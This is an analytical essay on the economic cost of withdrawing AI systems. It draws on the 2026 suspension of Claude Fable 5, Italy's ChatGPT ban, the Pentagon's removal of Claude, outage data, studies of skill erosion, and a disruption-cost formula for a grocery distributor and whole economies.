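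Anthropic removed the models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many requests also come from other companies' software, and Anthropic would have had to know who was using it. An order that covers only some users can therefore become a full withdrawal if the provider cannot tell users apart. A provider can stage a withdrawal by nationality, region or industry only if it has already built the necessary checks.

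Users kept access to Fable 5 for a few hours after the US government ordered its suspension. In a blog post, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes a script he set up to contact the model about once a minute. It worked until 9:59 p.m., about four and a half hours after the order arrived, and then returned an error message with advice to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

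A person can follow that advice at once, but a program that requests Fable by name gets the same error and may stop unless its programmers have prepared for this. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, recommends searching sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows for connections to the two models. Some companies may not have known they were using Fable, because their software automatically adopts the latest model. The firm also advises companies to check their contracts, testing procedures and industry rules before they switch. A bank that had a good substitute on Friday night, for instance, might still have had to test it before using it on Monday.

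The government allowed the models back in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it approved Mythos for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, and to customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft a little later.

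The model that returned was slightly different, so a company that had adapted its work to the June version could not get exactly that version back. Anthropic had added a safety filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases, but the filter also diverted a larger number of harmless programming requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model worse than before, with basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted.

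The 19-day suspension is weak evidence of what a withdrawal costs because it began three days after the launch, when hardly anyone could have reorganized a department around Fable or let an older tool lapse. Customers who had used Opus 4.8 on Monday could use it again on Saturday. They went without the benefit of whatever Fable did better for less than three weeks, but the disruption cost was probably close to zero except where software broke.

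In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure counts the people who could use the model, and very few of them can have depended on it by then. The episode is better evidence of how quickly a model can be withdrawn, since one letter led to the removal of a leading model worldwide in one evening. Anthropic disagreed with the order and argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

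### Italy without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users until late April. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses the ban to study what programmers did without ChatGPT. Its data cover more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain.

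The researchers compared activity from Monday to Thursday before the ban with activity from Monday to Thursday after it, leaving out Good Friday. If activity changed in Italy but not in the other three countries, the ban was the likely cause. For each user and day, they recorded whether the user had produced anything, such as new code or a review of someone else's code, and whether the user had closed an "issue" (a logged bug or request). They classed users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced.

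| Users | Days with any output | Effect of the ban | Days with an issue closed | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.1% | +0.6 points (not significant) | 1.4% | −0.5 points |
| Less experienced | 23.4% | +1.9 points (weakly significant) | 0.9% | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Experienced | 22.9% | −0.8 points (not significant) | 2.0% | −0.8 points (weakly significant) |

The ChatGPT ban had no clear effect on overall output. The margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 4 percent in the chance that a programmer produced something on a given day. Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. Projects accepted more of the changes they proposed, and they were about 10 percent more likely to be active in the first two working days, though this effect then shrank. Experienced users closed fewer issues, which are often routine work, but their other output hardly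 changed.

Beginners may have improved without ChatGPT because they had been losing more time to mistakes they couldn't spot than the tool saved them. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52 percent of 517 programming questions wrongly, and readers missed the errors 39 percent of the time. But ChatGPT may instead have just been a distraction, and there isn't enough data to tell which explanation is right.

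The ban was also easy to avoid. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped in Italy, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. Some of the programmers counted as having lost ChatGPT were therefore still using it or a similar tool.

An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, April 2023), had a much more dramatic result. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent for two working days and then recovered. "Output" meant releases, the finished versions of software that programmers publish for others to download. Releases are rare. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing one on a given day was 2.4 percent, and the ban lowered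 it by 1.2 percentage points. The paper found no significant change in broader measures of these users' activity, and no effect on users who listed no organization.

The first version covered about 8,000 users and compared Italy only with Austria and France. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced it with a version that covers more than four times as many users, adds Spain to the comparison, and counts releases as one part of a broader measure. The 50 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what Italy lost.

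Even the newer result dates from early 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and programmers used it by typing questions into a chat window and copying out the answers. By 2026 many were giving AI longer tasks to complete on its own, so losing access would mean losing that work as well as the answers. Beginners in Italy may have benefited from the ban because ChatGPT made so many errors, but it ran on a much weaker model than those available in 2026.

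### Seven months to remove Claude from the Pentagon

The US Defense Department had used Claude for much longer. Anthropic had provided it on the department's classified network since 2024, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). In March 2026 Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The military mainly used Claude to sort through large numbers of intelligence reports, and was using it in the war on Iran.

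Anthropic wanted its contract with the Defense Department to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk". Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that he gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider.

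CBS News published the order that followed, a memo dated 6 March from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. She gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and contractors the same period to stop using them on defence work. Only she could grant exemptions, and only for critical operations "where no viable alternative exists". Applicants had to submit a plan for limiting the risk.

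Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify that they had complied, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Davies also told officials to start with the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. An organization that wanted to minimize disruption would probably have practised on less important systems first. The department started with the critical ones because it saw Claude itself as the danger, and a failure there would do the most harm.

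Memos obtained for Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) show that the deadline moved twice. The table combines the memos with later reports.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban, with removal due by 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies orders removal within 180 days, by 2 September |
| 2 April | A nearly identical second memo restarts the 180 days, which now end on 29 September |
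| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order, less than a page long |
| 9 July | The Air Force's research laboratory tells contractors to report any use by 1 August and end it by 1 September |
| 10 September | A senior official says that about 90 percent of the work has moved |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the department has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, replacing the model on a classified network would take minutes, but retraining the people who relied on Claude would take much longer. It was also slow to find every system that used Claude, because software companies build on one another's products, and a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Claude. iNews24 (2026), a South Korean news site that summarized the BBC's report, attributes the delay in removing Claude to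 its presence in several different systems.

The 90 percent figure came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who told reporters that the move had "been great" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, the intelligence platform run by Palantir, had switched months earlier. Michael thought its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made it.

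Michael was defending his own department's policy, and the share of work moved measures progress rather than cost. Another official gave Vincent a less favorable account of GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription, and mainly complained that GenAI.mil could not run agents or connect to the official's inbox. This is one person's impression, and the department had mainly used Claude elsewhere. Still, a fallback with an equally good model can be far less useful if nobody has connected it to the other systems people use for work.

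The courts added uncertainty for contractors, who had spent the summer removing software that a judge might have let them keep. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California struck down the blacklisting on 27 August but left the department free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, hearing a separate case under a different law, upheld the designation by two votes to one.

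Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The Pentagon chose a planned withdrawal partly because it feared a sudden one it could not control.

By 5 October the department had moved its intelligence analysis to other models, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carried the BBC's story. This was a little over seven months after the announcement and more than five weeks after the original deadline. Conditions for the switch were unusually good. Rival companies wanted the contract, Claude kept working while the department replaced it, and Anthropic's chief executive had discussed a "smooth transition" with officials, Michigan Public's *Pentagon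 labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. The department also had no customers to lose. A private company with the same number of hidden connections might take as long to find them and lose business in the meantime.

### What outage reports measure

Most interruptions to AI services are accidental and end within hours. The network-testing company Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarizes Ookla's analysis of American reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026, including 3.72 million about ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two cloud computing services.

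Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The four AI services together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

The rise partly reflects the definition, which counts a day as a disruption when reports reach ten times the service's median. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 because few people used it, which pulled down its median for the whole period. By March 2026 it was receiving an average of 2,830 reports a day, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. If its median was, hypothetically, 200, an average day that month would have counted as a disruption. ChatGPT had four of the five worst days for any of the AI services, including one with about 68,000 reports,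 but its normal level is so high that few days reach ten times that number.

Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) notes that, by Anthropic's own records, programs could reach Claude 99.05 percent of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. That is poor for business software, but it means only about 20 hours of disruption. Ookla counted 39 disruption days for Claude in a largely overlapping 90-day period, so many of those days must have included only brief or partial failures.

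User reports are a better measure of annoyance than of lost output. They rise with the number of people who use a service, notice a fault and complain. Copilot's reports cluster on weekdays, which suggests that many come from people at work. Lost output depends on factors such as what the service was doing, whether anything else could do it and whether people caught up afterwards. A student who cannot log in may file a report despite losing nothing that matters. If a purchasing agent stops at three in the morning, a warehouse may be short of milk the next day even though no one filed a report.

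The harm an outage does also depends on when it happens. Suppose a grocery distributor's AI planner sends its orders to suppliers once a day, at 4 a.m. If the model behind it fails for two hours in the afternoon, the distributor loses nothing. If it fails from 3 to 5 a.m., the orders go out an hour late, and most suppliers will still fill them. But if it fails from 3 a.m. until noon, the distributor may miss the suppliers' deadline and lose a day's deliveries. Twenty hours of disruption in a quarter could therefore leave the distributor almost unaffected or without several days of fresh food, depending on when those hours fell.

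Outages could provide better evidence than complaints because they start without warning and affect both careful and careless users. Researchers would need to compare the work of people who lost a service with the work of similar people who did not, both when it failed and when it returned. *Beyond Code* (2025) makes this comparison for the Italian ban, using weekly data on developers in Italy, France and Portugal before, during and after it. A holiday or other coincidence might explain a change at the start of the ban but is unlikely to explain its reversal at the end. An outage of a few hours would still reveal little about a long withdrawal, since many people can wait for the service to return.

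Several AI services can also fail together, sometimes because of a fault at a cloud company whose computers they use. A fault at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 led to more than 315,000 outage reports in the United States, and one at Microsoft's nine days later led to nearly 96,000. In early September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had problems at the same time, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). In many reports, the problems were attributed to a Microsoft data centre region, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's incident history, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a reason.

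A company's backup AI provider would have been little help that day if both its main provider and its backup were among the four. Still, the damage seems to have been limited. When Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini failed together on one occasion, the University of Iowa's computing department, ITS, had seen no direct effect on campus users by the time it posted its notice. It told them to try again in a few moments and to use other tools for anything critical.

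### The combination nobody has observed

The table compares the services by how long people had relied on them and how good their fallbacks were, because the cost of a withdrawal should depend largely on both.

| Case | Prior use | Fallback | Length of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | 3 days | Good: an older model from the same company | 19 days |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 4 months | Good: workarounds and other tools | About 4 weeks |
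| Claude at the Defense Department, 2026 | About 2 years | Good: rival models and months to prepare | Permanent so far |
| Several chatbots at once, September 2026 | Up to nearly 4 years | Poor: the main rivals failed too | Brief |

No case involved users who had relied on a service for years, had a poor fallback, and lost the service for weeks. The September outage met the first two conditions, but it ended before most users had to find another way to work. The failure of crew-scheduling software at Southwest Airlines comes closer, though the software was not AI of this kind and the airline got it back.

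The gap in the evidence is partly the result of exemptions. The Defense Department offered them for critical work that had no viable alternative, where removing Claude would have cost the most. If other governments and companies do the same, the withdrawals they carry out will tend to be the less expensive ones, and their average cost will underestimate the cost of withdrawing a system that nobody can replace.

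## How skills and fallback arrangements wear away

A 2015 case at a Finnish accounting firm comes close to that missing combination, although the firm withdrew rule-based software, not modern AI. For seven years its accountants had used a program that calculated how much clients could write off each year on buildings, vehicles and machines. Managers dropped it because they wanted all accounting on one platform. The new platform could not do these calculations, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets.

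In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) report that three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do the calculations without the program. It had been so reliable that they had stopped checking its reports before sending them to the tax office, and they rarely opened the feature that explained its calculations. The firm had relied on one employee to keep up with the tax rules and teach the others, but that employee disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards.

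The program had also been making an adjustment that the remaining accountants did not know about. After the switch nobody made it, and the firm found out only months later, when the tax office and clients asked why balance sheets did not match. It had to hire consultants from the old program's supplier to trace the errors. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, reports a longer period of use, over a decade, and adds that the accountants could not tell managers everything the new platform needed because they did not know everything the old program did.

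One firm cannot show how common such losses are, but this one shows how practice, staff and software can all disappear while the work still seems to be going well. A distributor that adopts an AI planner could become dependent on it in at least five ways:

| Change | Cause | Sign that a firm can measure | Likely time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lose practice | They approve plans instead of making them | Time taken and errors made when they plan a day without the system | Months to years |
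| Experienced staff leave | The firm needs fewer planners and does not replace them | Number of employees who have planned by hand in the past year | Years |
| Old software and data feeds go | The firm stops paying to maintain two systems | Whether the old program can make a usable plan from today's data | One or two years of decay, then a sudden end |
| Stock and spare capacity shrink | Better forecasts make them look wasteful | Stock held, compared with the forecast errors of the fallback | Weeks to months |
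| Suppliers change | The firm favours those that suit the system | Share of purchases from suppliers that staff could order from without it | One or two contract periods |

The time scale for losing skills through lack of practice comes from studies of other occupations. The other time scales are rough estimates based on how often firms change staff, software, stock and contracts.

### How much skill people lose

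Colonoscopy is a useful test of whether skills fade because doctors look for the same growths with or without AI, which marks suspicious areas on their screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. After that, the doctors had AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

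The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload could have caused the decline.

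There is another reason to doubt that lost skill is the whole explanation. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, which is no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. If AI helps, as randomized trials have found, then the patients or the working conditions had probably changed as well. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors who have become used to it do worse without it.

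A Norwegian trial comes closer to a withdrawal because the researchers took the AI away. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
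|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after the removal than before AI. This is better evidence than the Polish study, but it does not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, a fall to roughly 23 percent is within the margin of error. The less experienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so the trial cannot fully separate the effect of AI from the passage of time. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) reasonably treats the Polish result as an early signal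 that needs further testing.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Werfelman (2015) reports on a NASA-led study in which 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They could still read their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Planning deliveries is mostly mental work of this kind, because a planner has to keep track of orders, stock and trucks.

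*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about manual control. It tested 126 airline pilots on a hand-flown approach and linked their fine control of the aircraft to practice and training. The researchers chose the pilots at random but did not randomly assign how much practice each one got, so other differences between the pilots could explain part of the result.

Radiotherapy planning may be the closest work to a distributor's planning. Specialists called dosimetrists decide how to aim radiation at a tumour while sparing healthy tissue. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed 42 staff at a group of hospitals through their first year with AI that drafts these plans. Planning became 15 percent faster. One dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least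 three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at manual planning, and one said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without the AI. When the researchers asked a couple of the dosimetrists to make a plan without it, they took longer than they once had.

These findings are mainly people's own impressions, and the study had no comparison group. But the hospitals' usual measures showed only improvement, so managers had no reason to suspect a problem. A distributor that tracks only deliveries and costs would miss such a problem too.

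There is little direct evidence of skill loss among dispatchers, buyers and warehouse staff, and none of these studies tested them. The failures at UNFI and Southwest Airlines show how such workers cope when software stops, but nobody had measured their manual skills beforehand, so it is unclear how much skill they had lost.

### Experiments that take the AI away

Randomized experiments give the clearest evidence of cause, because chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups are otherwise alike on average. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people. In one, participants solved 11 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant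 solved 71 percent of these, while those who had worked alone solved 77 percent.

An earlier experiment in the series found a much larger gap, 57 against 74 percent. But it excluded participants who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants with an assistant could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The larger gap is therefore probably an overestimate.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. This comparison cannot show cause, because participants chose how to use the assistant and the less motivated may have preferred answers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same weakness. It found that people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared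 with 3.86 for those who had not asked. But people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask.

A larger experiment on a more realistic task found no harm. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 Argentine adults to diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it. Those with AI did far better. Everyone then answered questions about the case without AI, and those who had used it did at least as well as the rest. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

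The two results can both be right. Cruces and colleagues tested what people remembered and understood about a case they had just worked on, while Liu and colleagues gave them new problems. The Argentine participants also earned more if they did well. Pay in the fractions experiments did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have stopped trying once the assistant was gone. Neither study can show what years of use do to a skilled planner. Ten or fifteen minutes with an assistant is too short to erase knowledge of fractions, and the people who worked alone had also practised more.

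### Twenty planners become nine

Staff turnover can weaken a fallback even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a distributor has 20 planners when it adopts an AI planner, and together they can plan all of its deliveries by hand. Each year 15 percent of those who remain leave, and the firm trains nobody else in manual planning. After five years,

20 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 9

are left. Suppose also that the volume to be planned grows by 8 percent a year.

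| Year | Planners who can work by hand | Volume (start = 100) | Share of volume they can plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 17 | 108 | 79% |
| 2 | 14 | 117 | 62% |
| 3 | 12 | 126 | 49% |
| 4 | 10 | 136 | 38% |
| 5 | 9 | 147 | 30% |

If lack of practice has also made the nine a fifth slower, they can plan only 24 percent. The distributor now depends heavily on software that may not have improved since it was installed.

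The size of the planning department can hide this. The firm may still employ 20 people there, but 11 of them might have joined after the AI planner was introduced and learned only to supervise it. Similarly, one of the Finnish accountants had never done the calculations by hand before the old program was introduced, so she had to learn the work from the beginning.

The 30 percent figure somewhat overstates the damage, because the nine planners would start with the fastest-selling products and cover more than 30 percent of sales. But the planners who leave may be the most knowledgeable, and the Finnish firm's most serious loss was a single person.

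### Old software, thinner stock and different suppliers

A distributor's old ordering program can become useless long before anyone deletes it. Staff add new products and warehouses only to the new system, and the data feeds change format. After two years, the old program may still open but order from a supplier that has closed, in pack sizes that no longer exist. Keeping it current means paying for a second system that is normally not used, so the distributor is constantly tempted to stop.

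Inventory can shrink much faster. A firm holds safety stock in case demand turns out higher than forecast, and a common rule for setting it is

safety stock = *z* × *σ*

Here *σ* is the typical size of the forecast error (its standard deviation) over the time a delivery takes, and *z* depends on how often the firm is willing to run out. For a 5 percent chance of running out before the next delivery, *z* is about 1.64.

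Suppose the old software's typical error for a product was 100 cases, so the distributor kept 164 in reserve. The AI planner reduces the error to 70 cases, and the distributor cuts its reserve to 115 without running out any more often. If it then withdraws the planner and the error returns to 100, a reserve of 115 leaves a 13 percent chance of running out, more than twice the chance before it adopted AI. If buyers working by hand forecast worse than the old software, with an error of 130, the chance is 19 percent, nearly four times what it was before AI. The risk would stay higher until the distributor rebuilt its reserve.

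The same is true of spare trucks and warehouse space. A firm that can predict its busiest day needs less capacity in reserve, but it will need that capacity again once its predictions get worse.

Suppliers may change more slowly, as contracts come up for renewal. An AI planner works best with suppliers that exchange data automatically, so the distributor may drop a local dairy that takes orders by phone. If the planner is later switched off, the dairy may have closed or found other customers by then. The system can also let a firm deal with more suppliers than its staff could handle. Without its negotiating agents, for example, Walmart would probably have to leave many small contracts alone or accept standard terms. A distributor with fewer usable alternatives is also more exposed to hold-up by its remaining suppliers.

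### How quickly a fallback can recover

The Finnish firm offers the best indication of how long relearning takes. It dropped its program in 2015, and its accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017. They taught themselves from tax law and the old program's manual. They could still open the program's records of past clients, so they compared its results with their own and worked out how it had made its calculations. The firm also made training compulsory and had staff write instructions for one another.

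Recovery therefore took up to about two years, though Rinta-Kahila and colleagues judged it from interviews, not tests. A grocery planner would probably relearn faster, because a buyer who orders too little milk finds out within days, while mistakes in tax accounts can stay hidden for months. However, nobody appears to have measured how long relearning takes in grocery planning, and a distributor has far less time to spare than an accounting firm.

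Using AI does not always leave people less skilled. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. Some experienced users also choose to stay in practice. One clinician whom Ehsan and colleagues interviewed made at least one radiotherapy plan a week without AI.

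The fallback can also be less capable than the system it replaces. If simple reordering software can handle 60 percent of the distributor's volume in year five, mostly tinned goods and other products with steady demand, the nine planners have to cover the other 40 percent. They can manage 24 to 30 percent of the total volume, which leaves a shortfall of 10 to 16 percent instead of 70 percent or more. The simpler software would need more safety stock, but this costs relatively little for products that keep for months.

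The distributor could fill the remaining gap by rehiring former planners or bringing in consultants, as the Finnish firm did. This should work well unless regulators have withdrawn a whole class of AI planners. Every distributor would then need the same people, and several years of such turnover would have left fewer of them to hire.

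## An estimate, and how far the comparison with planning carries

Lost skills and thinner stock make the first losses from a withdrawal larger and the recovery slower. For a whole economy these effects multiply, so a rough estimate of the disruption cost is

disruption cost = ½ × *s* × *q* × *m* × *T*

The result is a share of one year's output. *s* is the share of the economy's output that the withdrawn system coordinated, and *q* is the fraction of that output lost at first. The multiplier *m* accounts for losses that spread to other firms. It is 1 if there are none, and 2 if they equal the direct losses. *T* is the number of years until output recovers.

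Multiplying *s*, *q* and *m* gives the initial fall in total output. If output then recovers in a straight line, the total loss is the area of a triangle, which is why the formula includes a factor of one half. For the distributor alone, whose deliveries fell from 100 truckloads a day to 80 and recovered over 30 days, *s* and *m* are 1, *q* is 0.2 and *T* is 30/365. The formula gives a loss of 0.8 percent of a year's deliveries, or 300 truckloads, which matches the earlier calculation.

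The share *s* has to include all output that depends on the system's decisions, however little firms pay for the system. A distributor might spend a thousandth of its revenue on software that decides where all of its goods go.

| Illustration | *s* | *q* | *m* | *T* | Cost as a share of annual output | Cost for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good fallback | 10% | 2% | 1 | 1 month | 0.008% | $2.4 billion |
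| Poor fallback | 10% | 20% | 2 | 6 months | 1% | $290 billion |
| Collapse of the Soviet kind | 40% | 35% | 1 | 5 years | 35% | $10 trillion |

The inputs are assumptions, and the dollar figures use American GDP of $29.2 trillion in 2024. In the first case, an older model or simpler software takes over almost immediately. In the second, firms have not maintained their fallbacks and have to improvise. In the third, AI coordinates two-fifths of the economy, and output in that part falls as far as it did in the former Soviet economies.

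Losses from real software failures have so far been close to those in the first illustration. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) puts the combined American losses from a Microsoft outage and other recent failures at more than $6 billion, about 0.02 percent of annual U.S. output.

The multiplier *m* is 1 in the Soviet case because the 35 percent comes from an estimate for whole economies. That estimate already includes losses from factories that stopped because their suppliers or customers had, and a higher multiplier would count those losses twice. Setting *m* to 1 does, however, omit any harm to the remaining 60 percent of the economy. In the poor-fallback case, *q* describes only the firms that lost the system, so *m* has to account for the losses of other firms.

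Doubling any one input doubles the cost, so the inputs that could vary most matter most. The third illustration costs 4,200 times as much as the first because *T* is 60 times as long, *q* is 17.5 times as large and *s* is four times as large. The time to recover therefore has the most influence on the result, followed by the depth of the initial loss.

Five years is also short compared with the transition, in which output took about 16 years to fall and return to its old level. With *T* at 16 years, the third illustration would cost 112 percent of a year's output. A gradual fall doesn't change the calculation, since the area of a triangle depends only on its base and height.

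Poor values of *q* and *T* also tend to occur together, because a firm with no fallback loses more at first and takes longer to recover. Suppose a system coordinates 10 percent of output, *m* is 1, and *q* and *T* are either both good or both poor, with equal probability. Putting the average *q* and *T* into the formula gives a cost of 0.16 percent, but the average cost of the two outcomes is 0.25 percent. A calculation from typical values will therefore usually underestimate the cost.

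### Where the numbers could come from

For any single AI system, *s* is probably far below 10 percent today. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, 2026) reports that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity appears small so far.

But several products can depend on one model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) warns that when a widely used model fails, every firm that relies on it is affected at the same time. If distributors buy planners from five software companies and all five planners run on the same model, an order against that model withdraws all of them. In that case *s* has to cover everything the model coordinates.

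Two disasters give rough values for *m*. The Japanese earthquake suggests a little over 2, since supply links roughly doubled the national loss. The war in Ukraine suggests less. Korovkin and colleagues put the conflict areas' share of the country's GDP at 18.2 percent. If Ukraine lost all of that output, and output elsewhere fell by 5.5 percent, the total loss was 1.25 times the direct one. If firms had been unable to change partners, it would have been 1.4 times. (If production in the conflict areas fell by only half, the first figure rises to 1.5.)

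A multiplier of 2 is therefore at the high end for output, but it is not an upper limit. Customers of the firms hit by the NotPetya malware lost four times as much profit as the firms themselves, and Baqaee and Farhi's work implies that *m* grows with the size of the shock when an input is hard to replace.

*Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (Eslamimehr, 2026) is the most detailed source for *T*. It models companies that a court has ordered to stop using a software component. In its simulations, a bank that bought a substitute needed a median of 1.6 years to put it into service, and a mobile phone operator needed 1.4 years. The simulations use assumed ranges for each step, such as choosing a supplier and integrating its product. The results suggest that six months is optimistic for a firm whose old software no longer works. If *T* were a year and a half, the withdrawal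 in the poor-fallback illustration would cost 3 percent of annual output.

### What the transition regression adds

The 35 percent in the third illustration includes the effects of war, inflation and everything else that happened in those years. Blanchard and Kremer's regression gives some idea of how much disorganization might have contributed. Output of the average good fell by 46 percent, and the average good scored 0.72 for complexity, on an index where a good with a single input scores 0. Multiplying 0.72 by the smallest and largest coefficients gives

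0.72 × 22.4 ≈ 16 points

0.72 × 56.1 ≈ 40 points

Taken literally, this means complexity accounted for 16 to 40 points of the 46-point fall, and a good with only one input would have lost 6 to 30 points.

However, the calculation extends the line well beyond most of the data. Only four industries score below 0.5, and the lowest, cotton products, scores 0.19. Comparing the average good with cotton instead of an imaginary good with one input reduces the range to between 12 and 30 points. The theory also gives no reason to expect a straight line, because in Blanchard and Kremer's chain of firms, production continues until an outside offer passes a threshold and then stops altogether.

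The result also doesn't measure the share of the fall that disorganization caused. Output of complex goods may have fallen more because they were poorly made or because their producers could not get credit. The gap between complex and simple goods can also differ from the total loss, because the output of one good affects that of another. When a tractor factory closes, its steel and workers may go into simpler products, which makes the gap larger than the total loss. But farms that cannot get tractors grow less wheat, which reduces the gap and adds to the loss.

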